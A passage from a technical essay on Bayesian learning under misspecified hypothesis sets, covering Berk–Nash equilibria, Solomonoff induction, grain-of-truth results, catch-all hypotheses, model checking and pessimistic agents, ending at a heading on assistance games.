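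Posterior probabilities only compare the hypotheses in the set with one another, and they add up to 1 even if every hypothesis is poor, so the learner's confidence is no sign that it is right. When 60 of the 100 tosses are heads, the data are about 220 times as probable under the true bias as under 0.75, but this doesn't affect the posterior because the true bias isn't in the set. If the coin really had a bias of 0.75, the learner would reach odds of a million to one after about 32 tosses, so someone who knew only the odds could not tell the two cases apart. The number of heads would help, since a coin with a bias of 0.75 seldom gives as few as 60 heads in 100 tosses, but conditioning doesn't include this check.

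Leaving out the truth can even make a learner confident sooner. The learner from earlier spreads its prior evenly over biases from 0 to 0.4, while the true bias is 0.6. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, its posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.001, compared with 0.015 for a learner who allowed every bias from 0 to 1. The likelihood is still rising steeply where the narrower prior stops, so the posterior piles up against the edge at 0.4 and its width shrinks like $1/n$. Around a peak inside the allowed range, the width shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, treats this as a separate case because the posterior has to be magnified at a different rate to describe its limiting shape.

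### Ties between hypotheses

Several hypotheses may be equally close to the truth. Berk's theorem then confines the posterior to that group, but Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles within it. A fair coin and a learner who allows only biases of 0.3 and 0.7 show how this can happen. The two hypotheses have the same divergence, and with equal priors the odds on 0.7 are

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{\text{heads} - \text{tails}}.$$

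After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by around 100, and there is a 93% chance that the learner is more than 99.9% sure of one of the two biases. But the tosses favour neither bias in the long run, and the difference almost surely returns to zero infinitely often. The learner is therefore almost certain most of the time, but keeps switching between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

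In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) later gave conditions under which the posterior does settle on a single hypothesis, again without assuming that the truth is in the set.

### Patterns that Laplace's rule leaves out

A hypothesis set can also be wrong about how observations depend on one another. A learner who uses Laplace's rule allows the coin any bias but assumes its tosses are independent. Berk's theorem doesn't cover sequences with a fixed pattern, and how badly the learner does depends on the pattern.

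Under **strict alternation**, the forecast of heads tends to 1/2, as it did for the second of Lindley's scientists. A bias of $p$ has an average log-likelihood of $\tfrac12\ln p + \tfrac12\ln(1-p)$ per toss, which is highest at $p = 1/2$, so a fair coin serves as the closest hypothesis. This is tolerable for some purposes, since the learner expects 500 heads in the next 1,000 tosses and gets exactly 500. But someone who had noticed the pattern could predict every toss correctly.

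Suppose the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The proportion of heads never settles, so no bias stays closest to it.

| Tosses so far | Forecast of heads | 95% range for the bias | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 | 0.334 | 0.305 to 0.363 | 1,024 heads |
| 2,047 | 0.667 | 0.646 to 0.687 | 2,048 tails |
| 4,095 | 0.333 | 0.319 to 0.348 | 4,096 heads |

At the end of each block, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not occur in the next block, and it continues to favour that outcome for the first third of that block. The ranges narrow as the data accumulate, so the learner grows more confident each time in a bias that it will soon abandon. Someone who expected each toss to match the previous one would be wrong only at the start of each block, about 20 times in a million tosses.

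**A learner can get the frequency right and still make the wrong decision.** Suppose a pump works for 18 days, fails for two, and then repeats the cycle. Under Laplace's rule, the owner's forecast of failure approaches 10% a day, which is the correct frequency. The owner has a tank that holds one day's water. Refilling it on the first day of a failure costs 20 dollars, and a day without water costs 100. The owner puts the chance of failure on the second day at 10%, so the expected loss from leaving the tank empty is only 10 dollars. The owner therefore doesn't refill it and loses 100 dollars in every cycle, while someone who knew the pattern would pay 20. More data won't help, because the decision depends on whether failures come in pairs, and every hypothesis the owner considers treats the days as independent.

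A learner can also make a false assumption and still get the quantity they care about right. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who fits a curve to noisy measurements, assuming normally distributed errors, can still recover the true curve when the errors follow another distribution. The hypothesis closest to the truth then has the right curve despite its wrong error distribution. But divergence weights every feature of the data by its effect on the likelihood, so the closest hypothesis may or may not be right about the particular feature a learner needs.

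### When the learner's actions shape the data

In the examples so far, the learner's beliefs did not affect the data. But a firm that is learning how well its advertising works also decides how much to advertise, which affects the data it sees. The hypothesis closest to the truth may then depend on how much the firm advertises, which in turn depends on which hypothesis it believes.

In 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* as an action and a belief that support each other in the following way:

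- The action is the best one available, given the belief.
- The belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the outcomes that this action really produces.

Suppose a firm buys $x$ units of advertising at a cost of $x^2/2$, and its sales average $10 + 10x$. Its baseline, which is what it would sell without advertising, is 10. The return, which is what each unit of advertising adds to sales, is also 10. Profit is highest when $x$ equals the return, so the firm should buy 10 units. But the firm is certain that its baseline is 26, and it learns only about the return.

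If the firm buys 10 units of advertising, it sells 110 on average. It credits 26 to the baseline and the other 84 to advertising, so it estimates a return of 8.4 per unit and cuts its advertising to 8.4 units. Sales fall to 94, and it lowers its estimate to about 8.1. If the firm keeps each level long enough for new data to outweigh the old, it ends up buying 8 units. It then sells 90 on average, exactly as it predicts, since $26 + 8 \times 8 = 90$. Its profit is 58 when it could have been 60, but nothing in its sales figures contradicts its beliefs.

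An equilibrium is only a possible end point for learning. Buying 2 units with an estimated return of 2 also meets both conditions, but a firm that bought slightly more than 2 would raise its estimate, buy more again, and move towards 8.

Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack studied a similar case in 2018, in which a person overestimates their own ability and is certain of that estimate. They showed that the person's belief about everything else converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, where it is wrong.

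### Wrong estimates with the truth in the prior

The firm's mistake seems to come from its certainty about the baseline. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, show that a firm can also end up with a wrong estimate when it has excluded nothing. In their setting, sales in period $t$ are

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta x_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

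where the noise $\varepsilon_t$ is independent from period to period and normal with variance 1. The firm knows this equation but not the baseline $\alpha$ or the return $\beta$. Its prior is a joint normal distribution over the two, so every pair of values is in the support. It chooses $x_t$ by a fixed rule that depends only on its current posterior.

The rule must meet two conditions. It must be smooth when the firm is nearly certain, so that a small change in the posterior changes advertising only slightly. It must also satisfy *transversality*, which means that the firm changes its advertising if its estimate of the return changes, even when predicted sales at the current level of advertising stay the same. A firm that maximises each period's expected profit meets both conditions, except when it is exactly at the edge of a spending limit. If advertising costs $x^2/2$, for example, the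 firm always buys an amount equal to its estimate of the return.

Kaji and colleagues prove that, for almost all true pairs of values that meet the conditions, the estimated return converges to a wrong value with probability one under the true process. A firm that understood the theorem would be certain in advance that its estimate would end up wrong.

The firm can learn the return only by varying its advertising. If it buys almost exactly its past average, it learns almost nothing about the return from an unexpected rise in sales, so it attributes nearly all of the rise to the baseline. Its estimate of the return then hardly changes, so its advertising hardly changes in the next period.

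The gap between the firm's next purchase and its past average therefore changes by a random factor each period, roughly

$$1 + \frac{c\,\varepsilon}{V},$$

where $c$ measures how strongly advertising responds to the estimated return, and $V$ is the precision of that estimate. The factor averages about 1, but its average logarithm is negative. For comparison, suppose chance multiplies a gap by 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. One of each leaves 96% of the original gap, so over many periods the gap shrinks towards zero. As $V$ grows, the factor gets closer to 1 and the shrinking slows down. The hard part of the proof is to show that the gap still shrinks fast enough to keep the total information about the return finite.

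Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 firms with a true baseline and return of 10 each. All the firms had the same prior, centred on the true values, and differed only in the random noise in their sales. After 5,000 periods their estimates of the return had almost stopped moving. By then 56% of the firms overestimated the baseline and underestimated the return, and 44% did the opposite.

The theorem counts any error as a wrong value, however small, so a wrong value can still be close to the truth. The firm stops learning too early, but its posterior for the return keeps a positive variance, so it remains uncertain and need not become confident of something false. If the true values were drawn from the firm's own prior, its final 95% interval for the return would contain the truth 95% of the time.

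A second theorem describes a case closer to confident error. The true values are fixed, and the prior is concentrated near a wrong Berk–Nash equilibrium, such as a baseline of 26 and a return of 8. Concentrating the prior enough makes the probability that the posterior stays near that equilibrium forever as close to one as desired. Unlike the overconfident person in the 2018 study, the firm gives other baselines some probability and could in principle change its mind. But the theorem applies only if the firm starts with a strong opinion.

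Neither result contradicts the theorems on merging. The firm's forecasts of average sales become accurate at the level it chooses. It is wrong about what would happen at other levels, just as Kalai and Lehrer's players could remain wrong about moves that nobody makes. Doob's theorem doesn't apply because it requires observations from one fixed distribution, and the firm's choices keep changing the distribution of its sales.

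Transversality is essential, and it fails for a decision maker who always chooses the action whose predicted outcome equals a target. This person has no reason to act differently when the estimated return changes but the predicted outcome stays on target. In an example from Kaji and colleagues, such a person starts with a prior concentrated near the truth and learns both values completely with probability close to one. The results also assume that all relevant information comes from the firm's own sales. Data from competitors, or an experiment the firm was required to run, could reveal the true return. A firm that valued information for its own sake might choose to experiment, although the three authors report in a companion paper that their conclusions still hold when decision makers look ahead.

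### Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

If the firm bought 8 units forever, every pair of values with $\alpha + 8\beta = 90$ would predict its sales equally well. Berk's theorem doesn't determine how the posterior splits among tied hypotheses. With a finite list of hypotheses, the split depends on the prior. Alice and Bob, for instance, never changed their relative odds on the two explanations of Charlie's reports that implied the same forecasts. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that a learner with a continuum of hypotheses can come to favour one explanation over another that fits just as well.

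Jin's main example is a worker whose career has stalled. She wants to explain this by her ability $q$ and her circumstances $c$, each between 0 and 1. In her model, two measures of her results have means $q(c-d)$ and $q(q-c)$, where $d$ is a fixed threshold between 0 and 1. Both measures actually average zero. The divergence is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q^2\big[(c-d)^2 + (q-c)^2\big],$$

which is zero in two cases. Either she has no ability, in which case her circumstances could be anything, or her ability and her circumstances both equal $d$ exactly.

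After $t$ observations, the hypotheses that remain plausible are those with a divergence below about $1/t$. They form a strip around the explanation "no ability", with a width proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. They also form a disc around the explanation that both quantities equal $d$, with a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ and therefore an area proportional to $1/t$. The strip shrinks more slowly than the disc, so the odds on "no ability" grow roughly like $\sqrt{t}$. The worker ends up blaming herself, although her circumstances explain the data equally well.

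In general, the volume of hypotheses near an explanation with divergence within $\epsilon$ of the smallest shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*. The posterior concentrates on the explanations with the smallest coefficient. The coefficient is 1/2 for "no ability" and 1 for the alternative. An explanation has a lower coefficient if fewer quantities have to take exact values, or if the fit worsens more slowly when they are slightly off. If $(c-d)$ and $(q-c)$ in the worker's model were cubed, the alternative's coefficient would fall to 1/3, and she would blame her circumstances instead.

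The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The hypotheses form a bounded, convex set, and the prior has a smooth density that is positive everywhere on it.
- Every hypothesis gives positive probability to exactly the outcomes that can occur.
- The log-likelihood is an analytic function of the unknown quantities, which means that a power series represents it near every point.
- All the closest hypotheses make the same predictions.
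- Near a closest hypothesis, the average loss of log-likelihood is at least a fixed multiple of the average squared loss. This always holds if the truth is in the hypothesis set.

The fourth assumption rules out the tie between biases of 0.3 and 0.7, which make different predictions, but a supplement extends the result to some ties of that kind. The result also does not always break a tie. For the firm that buys 8 units forever, all the pairs that fit lie on one line and have the same coefficient, so the prior still matters.

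Jin then lets the learner choose among finitely many actions. A *singular equilibrium* is a Berk–Nash equilibrium whose belief is restricted to explanations with the smallest coefficient. If a learner acts optimally given its beliefs and settles on one action forever, that action must be a singular equilibrium. The learner therefore cannot settle forever on some Berk–Nash equilibria, including some good ones.

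One of these concerns a person who makes several decisions at once and is certain that her ability is lower than it really is. She can make an effort and choose carefully, or fall back on an effortless default. When all her decisions are right, small changes to them make no difference to her results. She could explain this by supposing that every decision is exactly right, or that the decisions don't matter at all. The first explanation requires an exact value for every decision, while the second requires only one exact value. With a single decision, she can go on believing that she has chosen correctly, but with three or more she comes to believe that nothing depends on her choices, so she stops making an effort and takes the default. Her results under the default are at least as good as she expects, given her low opinion of her ability, so she sees no sign of the loss.

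A singular equilibrium may not exist, and then the learner never settles on an action. Economists already knew that misspecified learners can cycle between actions, because the data from each action may favour a belief that makes another action look better. Jin shows that this can also happen when the truth is in the hypothesis set. In Jin's example, a scientist concludes from her poor results that she has no scientific ability, so she becomes a manager. From her results as a manager, she learns that she has some ability but her circumstances cancelled it out. She returns to science, sees the same kind of data, and again concludes that she has none. Such cycles arise only when the true values lie in a set to which the learner's prior gives probability zero.

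## How a learner might escape a wrong set of hypotheses

Conditioning only moves probability among the hypotheses a learner already has. To avoid excluding the truth, a learner can therefore start with a wider set or use some other step to change the set later. It can also keep its set and act cautiously, which limits the damage if the set is wrong. Most of these remedies also leave something out, so it matters what each one omits.

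### A prior over everything computable

Laplace's rule fails on strict alternation because it gives the alternating sequence probability zero. One repair is to give every pattern some weight, and Ray Solomonoff proposed a way of doing so in 1964. Call a probability measure *computable* if a program can work out the probability of any finite string of observations. There are only countably many programs, so a prior can give each computable measure $\mu_i$ a positive weight $w_i$ while the weights still sum to 1. The learner's own measure is then the mixture

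$$\xi(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x_1,\ldots,x_n).$$

This prior has a grain of truth whenever a computable measure generates the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, uses the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to show that the forecasts then become accurate, almost surely under that measure. The prior covers a coin with a bias of exactly 0.6, strict alternation, the ever-longer blocks of heads and tails, and the pump's regular cycle.

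It also assigns any data sequence, whatever produces it, at least $w_i$ times the probability that each computable forecaster $\mu_i$ does. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of $\mu_i$ by at most the constant $\ln(1/w_i)$.

But using the mixture means assuming that nature generates data by a computable process, and Sterkenburg finds that assumption hard to evaluate. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, the computational limits on statisticians did not apply to nature.

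Every prior makes some assumption of this kind. For any forecaster, a construction that goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963 produces a sequence that the forecaster fails to predict. At each step, the next outcome is heads if the forecaster gives heads a probability of at most one half, and tails otherwise. The forecaster therefore never gives more than an even chance to what happens next, so its probability for the first $n$ outcomes is at most $2^{-n}$.

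Applied to Laplace's rule, with ties going to tails, this construction generates strict alternation, the same sequence that defeated the second of Lindley's scientists. The rule starts by treating heads and tails as equally likely, so the first toss is tails. It then gives heads a probability of 1/3, so the second toss is heads. That restores the tie, so the third toss is tails, and the pattern repeats.

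Adding alternation to the prior produces a new forecaster, and the same construction yields a new sequence on which that forecaster fails. If a computer can run the forecaster, it can also generate the sequence, so every computable forecaster fails on some computable sequence. Solomonoff's mixture succeeds on every computable sequence, so no computer can calculate its forecasts.

Solomonoff and, more rigorously, Leonid Levin tried to avoid this problem by admitting programs that may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next outcomes can sum to less than 1. A computer can list all such programs, and the mixture over them belongs to the class it covers. A computer can also approximate the mixture's probability for any string from below, with estimates that only rise. But a forecast is a ratio of two of these probabilities, and estimates of a ratio can rise or fall. They eventually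 converge, but nobody can tell when they are close, so getting a forecast means stopping the calculation at some point. Sterkenburg points out that a computable rule for stopping turns the mixture into an ordinary computable forecaster, which has failures of its own.

The weights cause a separate problem, because they depend on the programming language used to write the programs. Defenders reply that enough data will make the choice of language irrelevant. They also answer the complaint about computability by saying that an approximation will do. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these two replies are incompatible, since no computable approximation behaves like the full mixture in the long run. Sterkenburg adds that advising a learner to approximate the mixture amounts to little more than saying to include as many hypotheses as possible.

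That advice still has some value, since a prior that included short repeating cycles would have helped the pump's owner. But even with a wider prior, any learner that somebody can build still excludes the patterns it can't compute.

### Learners that have to predict one another

Patterns of that kind arise naturally when the world contains other learners. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem about repeated games assumes that each player gives positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy, or something close to that. If the opponent is also a Bayesian who computes best responses, its strategy is usually more complicated than any of the strategies it considers. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

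Small examples are easy to find. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) describe one in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until they meet a defection, and then always defect. The best response is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and to defect from then on. That strategy is in the set each player considers possible, so both players have a grain of truth. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the set, the best response is no longer in it.

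Adding a missing hypothesis may not fix the problem for long when two players are learning about each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why. When a player adds the opponent's strategy to their list of hypotheses, their beliefs change, and with them their own best response. The opponent's list may not contain this new response. If the opponent adds it, the opponent's best response may change too, leaving the first player's list out of date again.

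Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a *reflective oracle*. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could settle. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "does program $T$ output 1 with a probability above $p$?", where $T$ may query the same oracle while it runs. A program could therefore query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. To avoid a contradiction, the definition lets the oracle answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$. In this example, the oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time and either answer is acceptable.

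Programs with access to such an oracle can represent every computable strategy, mixtures over their own class, and the best responses to those mixtures. Leike notes that a Bayesian using this class has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesians of equal power.

The 2016 paper dealt mainly with players who don't know the game they are in. Such players can have priors that contain a grain of truth and still play badly, because a cautious Bayesian may never try an action that looks dangerous. The paper's players therefore use *Thompson sampling*. They draw an environment at random from their posterior, act for a while as if it were the true one, and then draw again. Over time, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best response tends to 1.

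*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which the players know the game and simply maximise expected payoff. The paper applies the result to matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Players who care mostly about the current round come to choose heads and tails at random, in nearly equal proportions.

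The class still leaves out some strategies, because it is countable and the class of all strategies is uncountable in any nontrivial infinite game. The class of all strategies also has no member that dominates the rest. No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, although a program can approximate one in the limit. The most demanding requirement is that all the players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. An opponent with a different oracle could fall outside the class.

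A learner that is part of the world it predicts may also lack a true hypothesis about its own behaviour. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that combines Solomonoff's mixture with unlimited planning. It treats its own actions as coming from outside the world, and no environment it considers can contain a second AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant that uses the mixture to predict both its actions and its observations. The variant's hypothesis set is not guaranteed to include a program that produces those actions, so it may exclude the truth.

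They show that the variant can then fail in an almost trivial environment, where each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to every observation so far being a correct copy tends to zero. An adversary picks the actions in this proof, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose them itself. The failure also depends on the mixture's forecasts summing to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to sum to 1 at each step, it learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions are taken.

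As an alternative to the reflective oracle, Meulemans and colleagues propose a mixture over programs that can consult that same mixture. Agents that use it can predict themselves and one another consistently, but they must all start from the same prior. They may also consult the mixture only a limited number of times per action, which rules out optimal planning over an infinite future.

### Keeping some probability for "something else"

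A more modest remedy is to admit that the list is incomplete and reserve some probability for the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true. Philosophers call this hypothesis the *catch-all*, and Abner Shimony defended it in 1970. It technically satisfies Cromwell's rule, but a problem arises at the first observation, because the learner can't condition on the data without knowing how probable they are if the catch-all is true.

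The learner in the earlier example allowed a coin only the biases 0.3 and 0.75 when the true bias was 0.6. Suppose it now gives each of those biases a prior probability of 49.5% and keeps 1% for "something else". If it doesn't specify how likely heads is under "something else", it can still compare 0.3 with 0.75, but none of its three posterior probabilities has a definite value.

Suppose instead the learner gives each toss an even chance of heads under the catch-all. The catch-all's probability then rises from 1% to 38% after 60 heads in 100 tosses, and to about 95% after 120 heads in 200. But this assumption amounts to adding a fair coin to the list, so the catch-all doesn't reliably show when the listed biases are wrong. If the true bias were 0.7 and 70 of the first 100 tosses landed heads, the catch-all's probability would fall to about one in 100,000, although both listed biases would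 be false.

A more flexible catch-all could spread its probability over all biases, as Laplace's rule does, but it would miss a pattern of alternating outcomes. Any catch-all with definite likelihoods only adds more hypotheses, and updating can't give probability to anything still left out.

The catch-all can hold probability in reserve until someone thinks of a better hypothesis. Suppose that after the 100 tosses someone suggests a bias of 0.6. The learner could give this new hypothesis half of the catch-all's original 1%, as if it had done so before the first toss, and condition again on all the data.

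| | Original prior | Revised prior | After 60 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of 0.3 | 49.5% | 49.5% | below 0.0001% |
| Bias of 0.75 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 28% |
| Bias of 0.6 | not listed | 0.5% | 63% |
| Something else | 1% | 0.5% | 8% |

Adding the new hypothesis doesn't change the odds between the two old biases. A learner with no catch-all could make room by scaling down all its old probabilities by the same factor, which also preserves their ratios. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derived a rule of this kind from assumptions about choice in 2013 and called it *reverse Bayesianism*. The rule fixes the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities, but not how much probability the new one should get.

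That amount is hard to choose honestly after seeing the data. Someone could propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly these 100 results and then land heads forever. This hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, while the true bias gives them about $e^{-67}$. Even a prior of one in a billion, assigned after seeing the data, would leave the absurd hypothesis with almost all the probability. The next tail would refute it, but someone could then propose a new hypothesis that fits all the tosses so far.

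In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed a formal theory that lets a learner add hypotheses late. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* showed that their version can lose the usual guarantee of merging with the true hypothesis, even after someone proposes that hypothesis, but that a forward-looking version keeps a form of the guarantee. One forward-looking method gives a new hypothesis a share of the current probability and updates that share only on later data. If the true bias started with 1% and the bias of 0.75 with 99%, the true bias would need about 85 more tosses, on average, to become equally probable.

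Here the exclusion really does go away, but only when the right hypothesis turns up. Nothing in the rule generates it.

### Checking whether the whole set fits

A learner who has become almost certain that the coin's bias is 0.75 could tell that something is wrong by counting heads, even with no alternative in mind. A coin with that bias has only about one chance in 1,500 of giving 60 or fewer heads in 100 tosses.

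In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue that good Bayesian statisticians make such checks all the time, and that the usual philosophy of Bayesianism does not account for them. The statistician fits a model, simulates data from it, and looks for ways the real data differ. Gelman and Shalizi distinguish the "Bayesian agent", a fictional learner that can only condition on data, from the scientist who uses it. The scientist does not share the agent's certainty that some hypothesis in its set is exactly true, and in social science can usually be sure that every model in use is false.

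Their main example comes from Gelman's work on American voting. The first model let each state lean towards one party or the other, but assumed that income had the same effect on votes everywhere. Graphs of the fitted curves against survey responses showed that this assumption was wrong. A second model let the effect of income vary by state, and showed that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, that model failed too when the researchers tried to estimate the votes of different ethnic groups, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

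A check can detect only the kind of misfit it measures. If a statistician assumes independent tosses of a fair coin but the results strictly alternate, the number of heads will look normal. Counting the switches between heads and tails would reveal the pattern, since 100 tosses would contain 99 switches, while a fair coin would average 49.5. But the statistician has to think of counting switches, and then of a better model.

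Pietro Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012) gives an exact rule for switching. The learner holds one prior, keeps a weighted set of others in reserve, and sets a threshold for surprise.

1. If the news had a probability above the threshold, the learner conditions as usual.
2. If it didn't, the learner goes back to the collection and multiplies each prior's weight by the probability that prior gave to the news.
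3. The learner adopts the prior with the highest product and conditions it on the news.

Cleo was certain that her coin lands heads 40% of the time. Suppose she also keeps a second prior that puts all its probability on 60%, and gives it a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for her own. She will reconsider her own prior if it gave the evidence a probability below one in a thousand. She then hears that at least 60 of 100 tosses landed heads. The probability of this was about 4 in 100,000 under her own prior and 54% under the other. She switches to the second prior, and her probability that the coin lands heads 60% of the time goes from zero to one.

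No amount of conditioning could have done that. But departing from conditioning exposes Cleo to a set of bets that guarantees she loses money. Before the tosses, she will sell for 40 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if toss 101 lands heads, with the sale void unless at least 60 of the first 100 tosses land heads. If they do, she will buy the ticket back for 60 cents. She loses 20 cents in that case and breaks even otherwise, and a small side bet on whether there will be at least 60 heads can turn this into a certain loss. Conditioning would protect her from that loss, but it would leave her forecasts wrong by 0.2 forever if the coin is high, which seems much worse.

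A more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as one piece of news. Every exact string of 14 tosses has a probability below one in a thousand under Cleo's prior, so if she treated the whole string as one piece of news, she would reconsider after 14 tosses whatever happened. If she treated each toss as separate news, she would never reconsider, because she always gives heads a probability of 40%. The rule works only if she groups the outcomes sensibly, which again requires some idea of how she might be wrong. Her background collection can also exclude the truth, as her prior did.

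Switching hypotheses can work well in repeated games, where fixed priors have trouble. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Dean Foster and Peyton Young let each player hold a single hypothesis about the opponents' strategies, test it regularly against the opponents' recent moves, and replace it when it fails. The players need no prior knowledge of one another's strategies or payoffs. With suitable tests, their strategies are close to an equilibrium of the repeated game most of the time, but they don't stay there permanently because a test will occasionally reject a hypothesis that was working well.

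### Whether people notice what they left out

People aren't limited to conditioning, but two studies suggest that they often fail to spot a missing hypothesis even when the data keep pointing to it.

Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein studied seaweed farmers in Indonesia for *Learning Through Noticing* (2014). The farmers tie small pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in the sea and harvest them some weeks later. They paid attention to things like pod spacing, but 86% couldn't say how big their pods were. The researchers ran trials with 117 farmers in which they varied pod size on the farmers' own plots. The results suggested that pod size made a real difference to income and that farmers were not using the best sizes.

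Taking part in the trials did not lead the farmers to change their methods, even though the evidence was in front of them. They began to change only after the researchers gave them a summary of how different pod sizes had performed. In the three economists' model, a farmer thinks it possible that pod size matters, but too unlikely to be worth watching. The farmer therefore never collects the data that would correct this opinion, so a small prior probability can last as long as a prior of zero.

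In *Mental Models and Learning* (2024), Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel tested whether feedback corrects an error called *base-rate neglect*. A project has a 15% chance of success, and a test of it gives the right result 80% of the time. Out of 100 projects, 12 would succeed and test positive, and 17 would fail and test positive, so the chance of success after a positive test is 12/29, or 41%. People who neglect the base rate say 80%.

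The participants faced the problem for 200 rounds and learned after each one whether the project had succeeded. The experimenters told one group the 15% and 80% figures at the start. Another group had only the feedback, and it ended up closer to the correct answers. The extra information was accurate, but it let people form a wrong theory that they were confident in, and they then paid less attention to the results.

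Both studies show that people don't automatically check their models as the scientist does in Gelman and Shalizi's account, though neither shows that anyone had a prior of exactly zero. The farmers needed outsiders to draw up the right summary, and the outsiders could do that because they already thought pod size might matter.

### Choosing for the worst case

A learner that can't be sure of its hypotheses could at least avoid relying heavily on them. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines such an agent. It ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models, then chooses the plan for which that lowest value is highest.

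Suppose three models have probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. The agent considers the first two, which cover 96%.

| | First model (70%) | Second model (26%) | Third model (4%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the bold plan | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Reward from the safe plan | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

An ordinary Bayesian picks the bold plan for its higher average. The pessimistic agent compares 0.1 with 0.6 and picks the safe one.

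A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. At each step the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posteriors. If these models predict that the mentor would do better than the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own results by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a suitable class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance, so this result can cover disasters they haven't thought of.

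All of this assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models. Pessimism gives more influence to models with low probability, but a model with probability zero is never considered, however pessimistic the agent is. Cohen and Hutter suggest using a class of models as wide as Solomonoff's to make the assumption harmless, but then the agent cannot be run exactly.

In Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism*, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the learner judges a plan by its worst expected result over the set. A betting game shows the difference this makes. A very good predictor called Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions, A or B, to ask the player. The answers to the two questions are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. The player may bet on yes or no, winning \$1.10 if right and losing \$1 if wrong, or may decline.

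Bob is an ordinary Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no bearing on the answer. Whatever distribution he holds, he must give yes or no a probability of at least one half once he hears the question, so a bet always looks worth at least 5 cents. But Omega knows the answers, foresees Bob's bets, and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. If Bob would bet yes on both questions, the four equally likely cases are these:

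| Answer to A | Answer to B | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A | wins \$1.10 |
| Yes | No | B | loses \$1 |
| No | Yes | A | loses \$1 |
| No | No | A | loses \$1 |

He loses 47.5 cents on average. He could predict this loss only if he had a hypothesis in which the question depends on how he is going to bet, and his assumption excludes that.

Ingrid, who follows infra-Bayesianism, takes as her hypothesis the set of all distributions in which the answers have the stated probabilities and Omega picks the question by any rule. However she bets, she loses 47.5 cents on average under some distribution in the set. Declining costs nothing, so she declines. If Omega in fact picks the question by tossing a coin, she passes up a bet worth 5 cents.

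A hypothesis of this sort can describe one part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The hypothesis "Each observation repeats my last action, and my actions could be anything" covers uncountably many histories, and no list of single distributions could give every one of them positive weight. It describes the environment in which the variant of AIXI failed when an adversary chose the actions. The advantage over a wider prior is that the learner no longer needs an exact description of a world more complicated than itself.

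This approach still needs at least one partial description to be true. If observations followed the actions by some rule that none of Ingrid's sets allowed, she could be as wrong as Bob. She could guard against that by including the set of all distributions, which excludes nothing. But the worst case over that set is equally bad for almost any plan, so it would give her no reason to choose one over another.

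## Assistance games: an AI whose prior excludes what its overseer wants

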